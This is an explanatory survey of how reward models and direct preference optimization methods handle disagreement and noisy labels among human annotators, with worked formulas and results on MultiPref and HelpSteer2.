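Zhang and colleagues proposed a reward model that gives each response a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which represents how much annotators differ about it. The model treats one annotator's opinion of a response as a random draw from a normal distribution. The difference between the annotator's opinions of A and B then also has a normal distribution:

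$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for people judging similar responses alike, and it rises with the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. Fixed cutoffs turn the difference between the two responses' scores into a label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction is a slight preference, and a larger one is a significant preference. The area under the difference's probability density in each range is the predicted share of annotators who give that label. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations so that the predicted shares are close to the actual ones.

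Suppose two responses have equal means and $\rho$ is 0. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts that 76% of annotators will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If both are 1.5, it predicts 19% ties, with 24% of annotators significantly preferring each response. A single score per response would treat the two cases alike.

After training, the model predicts that the response with the higher mean is better. It flags a pair as contested if the gap between the means is small compared with the standard deviations. AUROC measures how well this flagging works. It is the chance that a random contested pair scores as more contested than a random uncontested pair, and guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, AUROC rose from 0.458 for the standard model to 0.615, with no loss of accuracy in predicting choices. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 0.482 to 0.582,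 and a model that predicted the whole distribution of 1–5 scores reached 0.648 with slightly lower accuracy.

The gain is modest, since at 0.615 the model still puts the two pairs in the wrong order almost four times in ten. The starting point was also unusually low. For the standard models, the researchers treated a small gap as a sign of a contested pair, but the scores below 0.5 mean that these models tended to give contested pairs larger gaps. Nemotron, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.400, and would score 0.600 if a large gap were treated as the sign of disagreement instead.

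Labels for ties and preference strength help set the scale of such a model. Fang and colleagues prove that choices between two responses are not enough to set it, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. With fixed cutoffs, doubling would change the predicted share of ties. For datasets without such labels, they add two coarse judgments of each response, whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one, and prove that these are enough to recover its mean and standard deviation. On MultiPref, adding these judgments raised RewardBench accuracy from 73% to between 78% and 82%, but brought no clear improvement on PPE-P. Other AI models supplied the judgments, so some of the gain may come from those models' existing ability to judge quality.

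Detecting contested pairs is useful for evaluation as well as training. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI evaluator picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's contested pairs, compared with 73.1% of the agreed ones. When one response in a contested pair complied and the other refused, the evaluator preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model designed to refuse whenever some users would want it to will therefore score lower. The researchers also used their HelpSteer2 model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply, and WildBench's evaluator preferred the complying response every time.

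### Three explanations for an even split

Variance measures how much annotators disagree but not why. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines what the labels themselves can reveal about the cause. If annotators split 50–50 on a pair, they may all be guessing, so that each person's answer could go either way on any occasion. Half may firmly prefer one response and half the other. Or nobody may have a preference, and annotators pick one only because the form requires it, as with the non-attitudes described in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

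Saravanan and colleagues describe each annotator by $m$, the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B. The average of $m$ over annotators, $\mu$, measures their overall preference. The variance of $m$ across annotators, $\tau$, measures persistent disagreement, the part that would remain if each person were asked again. $\alpha$ is the share of answers that would be neither A nor B if the form allowed it.

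| Explanation of a 50–50 split | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Same annotator changes answer | Would abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous data with forced choices show only the share of votes for A, which equals $(1+\mu)/2$. All three explanations predict the same share, so developers can't tell them apart by collecting more such data or using a better algorithm. An uneven split narrows the possibilities only a little. If A gets 70% of the votes, persistent disagreement can still lie anywhere between 0 and 0.84. The distinction matters because developers should average away guesses, might adapt the model to each of two camps, and should rewrite or drop a question on which nobody has a preference.

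An option to abstain reveals $\alpha$ directly, and repeat questions reveal $\tau$. An annotator with lean $m$ gives two different answers to the same question with probability $(1-m^2)/2$. Two randomly chosen annotators disagree with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$. Averaging the first expression over annotators and subtracting it from the second leaves half the variance of $m$, so

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

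where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the disagreement rate between annotators and $D_{\text{same}}$ the rate at which annotators contradict themselves. If different annotators disagree 50% of the time and the same annotator changes his or her answer 10% of the time, persistent disagreement is 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two equal camps whose members each side with their own camp 95% of the time would produce this result.

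The formula also shows how inconsistency limits persistent disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators failed to repeat their choice 32% of the time. Different annotators can disagree at most 50% of the time on average in a forced choice, so persistent disagreement on such questions could not exceed 0.36. The study was small, so this limit is rough. But a developer who sees annotators split evenly should not assume that they form two groups with stable, opposing preferences.

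### What repeat questions require

The method assumes that an annotator's second answer is a fresh judgment. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem to have a firmer opinion than they do. If everyone guesses the first time but half of them remember and repeat their answer, the self-contradiction rate falls from 50% to 25%, and the formula gives a persistent disagreement of 0.5 when the true value is 0. A longer delay between the two questions reduces this error but gives people more time to change their minds, which lowers the estimate.

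Saravanan and colleagues also assume that people without a preference choose each response equally often when the form makes them choose. If 20% of annotators have no preference and all pick whichever response comes first, an even split among the others becomes a 60–40 vote, and anonymous labels no longer give even the correct overall lean, the one quantity they were supposed to provide.

The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data that they generated to match their own assumptions. Each simulated question had 512 anonymous labels, plus up to 64 pairs of repeated answers and 64 answers with an option to abstain. With all three kinds of data, a simple rule could reliably determine whether to average, personalize or ask again. Real datasets have far fewer labels per question. MultiPref has four labels per pair, and *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) notes that with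 three annotators, a 2–1 split could mean only that one person misread the text. Developers could still apply the formula to averages over many pairs, without classifying any single pair. For example, they could compare persistent disagreement about tone with persistent disagreement about factual accuracy.

### When a dissenting label is an error

Even a perfect estimate of persistent disagreement would not show who is right. Annotators can be consistently wrong about a medicine's dosage, but they may consistently disagree about humor without anyone being wrong. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether disagreement should count as error depends on which of three roles the annotators have.

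One role of annotators is to apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. In that role, a label is an error if the designers would have chosen differently, no matter how many annotators agree with it. OpenAI's InstructGPT project largely worked this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favored hiring annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

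In the second role, annotators provide evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as the correct dosage, there is a right answer, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to find it as long as most annotators are competent and err independently. If it concerns what a community finds offensive, the division of opinion is part of what the developer wants to know. For example, if 30% of a representative sample objects to a lyric, labeling the lyric inoffensive by majority vote discards that percentage.

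In the third role, annotators have authority to decide, somewhat like a small legislature. Coyne recommends this for questions such as whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. A majority vote may decide the question, but annotators in the minority have not made a mistake. For the annotators to have this authority, they must be a random, representative sample, and the developer must agree to be bound by the result. Paid annotators who meet a language or residence requirement, like those who labeled MultiPref and HelpSteer2, are not such a sample. A developer also undermines this role by removing annotators who disagree with company policy.

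Coyne assigns questions of style mainly to the first role, since companies may decide how their products talk. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed over length and format. On Coyne's view, if the company wants short answers, a vote for the long one is an error, even if it is sincere. A critic could reply that annotators often know better than designers what users like, and Coyne allows for a mixture of the first two roles in such cases. More generally, Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for each quality, with its own instructions and its own rule for combining votes. Coyne acknowledges that this costs more and that developers would still have to decide how much weight to give each quality.

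Coyne suggests that ambiguous instructions may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. InstructGPT's annotators, for example, had to judge whether responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left open whether to apply the company's standards, the public's or their own. Such disagreement would appear persistent when annotators were asked the same question again, because someone who reads the task one way will probably read it the same way next time, but clearer instructions might remove it.

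## What direct preference optimization and its variants assume about annotators

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. It is simpler and takes less compute than the three-stage pipeline, and it has become a standard way to fine-tune open models. DPO still includes a model of the annotator, because its loss function contains the Bradley-Terry formula with a different quantity in place of the score.

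### From scores to log-ratios

The derivation in Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, starts from the last stage of RLHF. There the policy $\pi$ maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for a given reward has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

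$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and since $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

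$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO trains the policy to maximize the probability this formula assigns to the recorded labels. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The implied score gap is then 0.14, so the formula predicts that annotators prefer the chosen response 53% of the time. To produce a gap of 1, training would have to change the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 22,000.

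DPO keeps the homogeneity assumption, that all annotators share the same preferences, because its policy has no input for who is judging. It also assumes that labels are independent and that the error rate depends only on the gap in implicit reward between the two responses. Shirali and colleagues prove that when annotators follow different Bradley-Terry models, their pooled choices do not in general follow any single Bradley-Terry model. No policy can then fit those choices exactly, even with unlimited data.

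Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2024, drops the logistic link between preferences and choices. When every label favors the same response, DPO can always improve its fit by widening the gap between the two responses, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts unanimity only when the gap is infinite. IPO pools all annotators' labels, as DPO does, but uses a squared error around a fixed target. If a share $p$ of the labels favors one response, the best gap for that pair is proportional to $2p-1$, so it is five times as large for a unanimous vote as for a 60% vote.

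KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in the same year, doesn't assume that annotators compare responses. Annotators mark single responses as desirable or undesirable, and the loss function treats each mark as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, following Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. KTO assumes the same value curve for all annotators. The curve flattens at both ends, so a label that strongly contradicts the policy has little influence.

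### Correcting for a known flip rate

Two well-known corrections assume that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is reversed at random. Let $\ell$ be the DPO loss for a label as recorded and $\bar\ell$ the loss for the opposite label. Conservative DPO (Mitchell, 2023) smooths the labels, and robust DPO (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the loss of the reversed label:

$$L_{\text{conservative}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell + \varepsilon\,\bar\ell, \qquad L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\bar\ell}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

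At a flip rate of 0.2, the robust weights are 1.33 and −0.33. To see why they work, write $L$ for the loss on the true label and $L'$ for the loss on its reverse. The recorded label is true 80% of the time, so the average loss is

$$0.8\,(1.33L - 0.33L') + 0.2\,(1.33L' - 0.33L) = L$$

The terms in $L'$ cancel, leaving the loss that clean labels would have given. Conservative DPO does not recover that loss, and is better understood as a guard against overconfidence than as a way to undo the flips. Suppose annotators truly prefer one response 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. With 20% of labels flipped, the recorded share is 74%, and ordinary DPO learns a gap of 1.05. Conservative DPO smooths the flipped labels further and learns 0.59, while robust DPO recovers 2.2.

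When each pair has only one label, the robust correction can let a flexible policy overfit that label even more than ordinary DPO does, because the loss on a single pair falls without limit as the gap in favor of the recorded label grows. Labeling errors cancel only over many similar pairs.

Published comparisons are also confusing, because authors use the names loosely. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes Chowdhury and colleagues' method as label smoothing. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) attributes its "rDPO" baseline to a paper by Park and colleagues about response length. It therefore helps to check which formula a result refers to before relying on it.

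More recent methods estimate which labels are wrong. PLC-DPO divides each pair's influence among keeping the label, reversing it and treating the pair as a tie, depending on how strongly the policy favors the response labeled as better. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO), Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each pair a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the label, 0.5 ignores it and 0 reverses it. They tested RW-DPO by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons with randomly flipped labels. The table gives the percentage of responses that a separate reward model scored higher than those of a policy trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels.

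| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9 | 43.9 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

Conservative DPO did worse than no correction, as expected from the arithmetic above. The success of the last two methods is harder to interpret, because a good win rate does not prove that a method has found the wrong labels. Both also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped (53.8 and 52.8), so part of their advantage is unrelated to the inserted errors. At a 30% flip rate, their win rates were about the same, even though 51% of RW-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs and only 30% of PLC-DPO's did, no more than if it had been spread at random. Cho, Ahn and Yun report better detection in their own runs, where PLC-DPO ranked a flipped pair as more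 suspicious than an intact one about 73% of the time at a 20% flip rate.

### Flips that follow a pattern

Randomly flipping labels shrinks the gaps between responses but leaves their order intact. Real errors may depend on length, tone or topic, and such errors can change the order. Cho, Kim and Kim compared the two cases on a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's public preference data. They included Dr. DPO, a correction that guards against the worst plausible noise. With 20% of labels flipped at random, Dr. DPO ranked 64.2% of test pairs correctly, against 62.9% for ordinary DPO. When the flips favored shorter responses, Dr. DPO's accuracy fell to 49.2%, below ordinary DPO's 54.3%. At a flip rate of 40%, the figures were 44.9% and 52.0%.

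The methods may rank differently at other flip rates, since Dr. DPO was well ahead with 10% length-dependent flips (62.1% against 51.7%). Ordinary DPO's accuracy also rose between 10% and 20%, which suggests that single results in this test are noisy. The researchers' own method gives less weight to pairs whose gap shrinks most when they nudge the policy's parameters in an unfavorable direction. At a 20% flip rate, it scored 64.9% with random flips and 58.3% with length-dependent ones, so it too did worse when flips depended on length.

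In a simulation, Luo and colleagues generated labels from a known linear reward, flipped some of them, and measured the error in the estimated reward. Robust DPO reduced ordinary DPO's error by 36% when the flips were random, but by only 17% when they depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. In both cases, almost all the improvement was in the size of the estimated reward. Its direction, which determines how responses rank, was as far off as under ordinary DPO. RW-DPO improved the direction slightly, but when flips depended on the unrelated feature, its error was still about three times that of a model trained on the correct labels (0.526 against 0.167).

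Having only one label per pair also limits how well any method can detect flipped labels. An honest annotator sometimes picks the lower-scoring response, and that label looks exactly like a flipped one. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true gap in scores, and gave a flip a prior probability of 50%, would misjudge whether a label had been flipped with probability $1/(1+e^{|\text{gap}|})$. That is 27% at a gap of 1 and 12% at a gap of 2.

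Methods that correct suspicious labels may also reverse sincere minority preferences. They treat a label as a likely error when the policy ranks the two responses the other way, and the policy has been trained mostly on the majority's labels.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

When a dataset records who gave each label, it is possible to judge the annotators as well as the labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a technique that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Its method, RGPO, estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, a table of how often that person reports A, B or a tie for each possible true preference. Since the true preferences are unknown, the algorithm estimates them from the labels and the current matrices, updates the matrices to match, and repeats until the estimates settle.

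Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time prefers response A, and two who are each right 60% of the time prefer B. If we ignore ties and start from even odds, the odds for A are 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4. RGPO would give A an 80% chance of being the better response, although the majority chose B.

RGPO then removes pairs it classifies as ties and gives less weight to pairs whose votes are more evenly split after adjusting for annotator reliability. With four equally reliable annotators and a scaling constant of 1, the weight is 0.88 for a 4–0 vote, 0.59 for 3–1 and 0.50 for 2–2. Removing ties is the more drastic step, and it raised the share of discarded pairs from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2.

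Huang and colleagues added RGPO to DPO, IPO and the related method SimPO, using two base models, two datasets and three benchmark scores. RGPO improved the score in 32 of the 36 comparisons, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6% with DPO on MultiPref. All four declines were with Qwen2.5-7B, the other model, whose Arena-Hard score with DPO on MultiPref fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gains were with SimPO, which had failed badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO. Adding RGPO on that dataset raised Llama's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.3% to 25.6%, still below the 31.6% it had before any preference training.

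Most of the benefit seems to come from the new labels and the removal of ties. In a test with DPO on MultiPref, weighting by agreement without the reliability estimates gave no clear improvement over ordinary DPO. But the HelpSteer2 results cannot show that estimating each annotator's reliability helps, because that dataset does not identify its annotators. The researchers instead treated everyone who gave the first label on a pair as one annotator, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on up to six. About 1,000 people labeled HelpSteer2, so each of these six "annotators" combines the labels of many people.

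RGPO also assumes that every pair has one true preference. Huang and colleagues say they do not mean to force a single correct answer, and that the true preference is only a statistical device for combining labels. But suppose 70% of annotators always prefer the shorter response, 30% always prefer the longer one, and the pairs differ only in length. The algorithm would probably estimate that the minority is almost always wrong, and would then count a minority annotator's vote for the longer response as evidence for the shorter one.

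Real annotators are less neatly divided into reliable and unreliable. On MultiPref, their estimated reliability averaged 0.65, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The premise is reasonable for factual errors, or where annotators are supposed to apply the designers' standards. But Zhang and colleagues found that many disagreements come from differences in taste, and in those cases "reliability" partly measures how closely someone agrees with the majority. This would not show up on either benchmark, because an AI judge picks the winner on both.

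### What DPO learns from people who differ

If annotators want different things, a developer who trains a single policy has to decide how to combine their preferences. Shirali and colleagues propose maximizing the average reward across types of user. Building on work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, they prove that with enough data DPO instead ranks responses by their Borda count, the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative from the dataset. The same holds for a standard reward model.

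Their example concerns the length of summaries. Three types of user are equally common, and each follows the Bradley-Terry model with the rewards below.

| User type | Short | Medium | Long | Chooses medium over long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.7% |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 73.1% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 | 50.3% |

Medium summaries beat long ones 50.3% of the time and, by symmetry, beat short ones equally often. DPO therefore ranks medium summaries first, although they have the lowest average reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a reference policy that produces all three lengths equally often, optimizing the average reward would produce 28 long summaries for every medium one, while DPO would produce slightly more medium summaries than long ones.

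Borda counts also depend on which responses the developer happened to include. In another of the paper's examples, raising a third response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. To see how common this is, the researchers estimated political groups' rewards from 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top answer on 136.

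Whether medium summaries are the wrong choice depends on how one interprets the rewards. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 4 means only that a person makes the same choice 98% of the time. Users A and B may care four times as much about length as user C does, or they may only choose more consistently. Averaging the rewards treats more consistent choices as stronger preferences. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that how to combine preferences is a social and policy question, and that in some cases a reward function may not exist.

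### Why anonymous labels are not enough

A developer who does want the average reward cannot learn it from anonymous data. If everyone in the summary example instead preferred medium summaries to long ones very slightly, with a gap of 0.013, they would still choose medium 50.3% of the time. The labels would be the same, but the average reward would favor medium summaries in this population and long ones in the original. This is related to the result by Saravanan and colleagues that the reason annotators split cannot be determined from vote shares.

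Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of labels from the same person permit a partial correction. DPO in effect applies the logistic function to the average gap, when it should average the logistic function over people. The leading error depends on how much the gap $\Delta$ varies between them:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

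In the summary example, the average gap between medium and long is −0.33. DPO's formula converts this to a 41.7% chance of choosing medium, and the correction raises it to 48.9%, much closer to the true 50.3%. To estimate the variance, developers train a second model to predict how often the same person would make both of two given choices. If annotators make both choices more often than expected by chance, their preferences differ. In a small simulation, the corrected policy came closer to the best one, and corrections stronger than the theoretical recommendation worked even better.

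If one user of each type labels every pair, DPO can learn the average reward exactly by training only on unanimous pairs, with a suitably rescaled loss. In the example, all three types choose medium over long 2.5% of the time and long over medium 6.9% of the time, so the unanimous labels correctly favor long. The other 91% of the time, the types disagree and their labels go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer must discard every pair with disagreement. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores makes use of these pairs, but it requires more computation and knowledge of which type each user belongs to.

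They also tested the unanimous-pair method on a language model with 8 billion parameters and three simulated length preferences. The policy's agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. Separate reward models trained on the same two kinds of data reached 89.6% and 93.9%, so in this test skipping the reward model reduced agreement far more than ignoring the differences between users did.

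Asking each person to rank three responses is another way to link one person's choices. Chidambaram and colleagues (2025) argue that rankings of three or more responses can identify hidden types of user when each person gives only a few labels, but two-way comparisons cannot. A user of type A would usually rank the summaries long, medium, short, and a user of type B would usually rank them in reverse. This pattern would be hidden if a different person judged each pair.

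### Does the majority get its way?

The response with the highest Borda count can also differ from the one a majority prefers. Suppose 51% of annotators firmly rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each alternative, but B has the higher Borda count because nobody ranks it last. A reward model or DPO policy trained on all the votes would put B first.

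Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reply that standard RLHF does respect majorities under conditions common in practice. They assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses. They prove that if one response beats all others in the resulting labels, the reward model ranks it first, and that if the labels form a consistent ranking, the reward model reproduces that ranking.

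The proof is sound, but when only one annotator judges each pair, the "majority" is a single vote. In the example above, if a different random annotator judges each pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 26% of the time. The reward model would then reproduce labels that usually don't rank the population's favorite first. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a result of developers saving money on labels.

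A stronger result holds for pairs with several annotators. If developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, the reward model ranks responses by how many others they beat, and A comes first. This is a good reason to use majority labels when the aim is majority rule, but those labels would still favor the medium length in the summary example.

### Which datasets record who gave each label

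Few public preference datasets have several labels per pair, and many omit annotator identities. Huang and colleagues found that MultiPref includes these identities but HelpSteer2 does not. PRISM and PluriHarms also link labels to individuals, but those labels are ratings of single items.

MultiPref suits most of the methods described here. Developers can use it to estimate confusion matrices, or to pair labels from the same person for the correction to DPO. Both uses require only a code number for each annotator, not a name.
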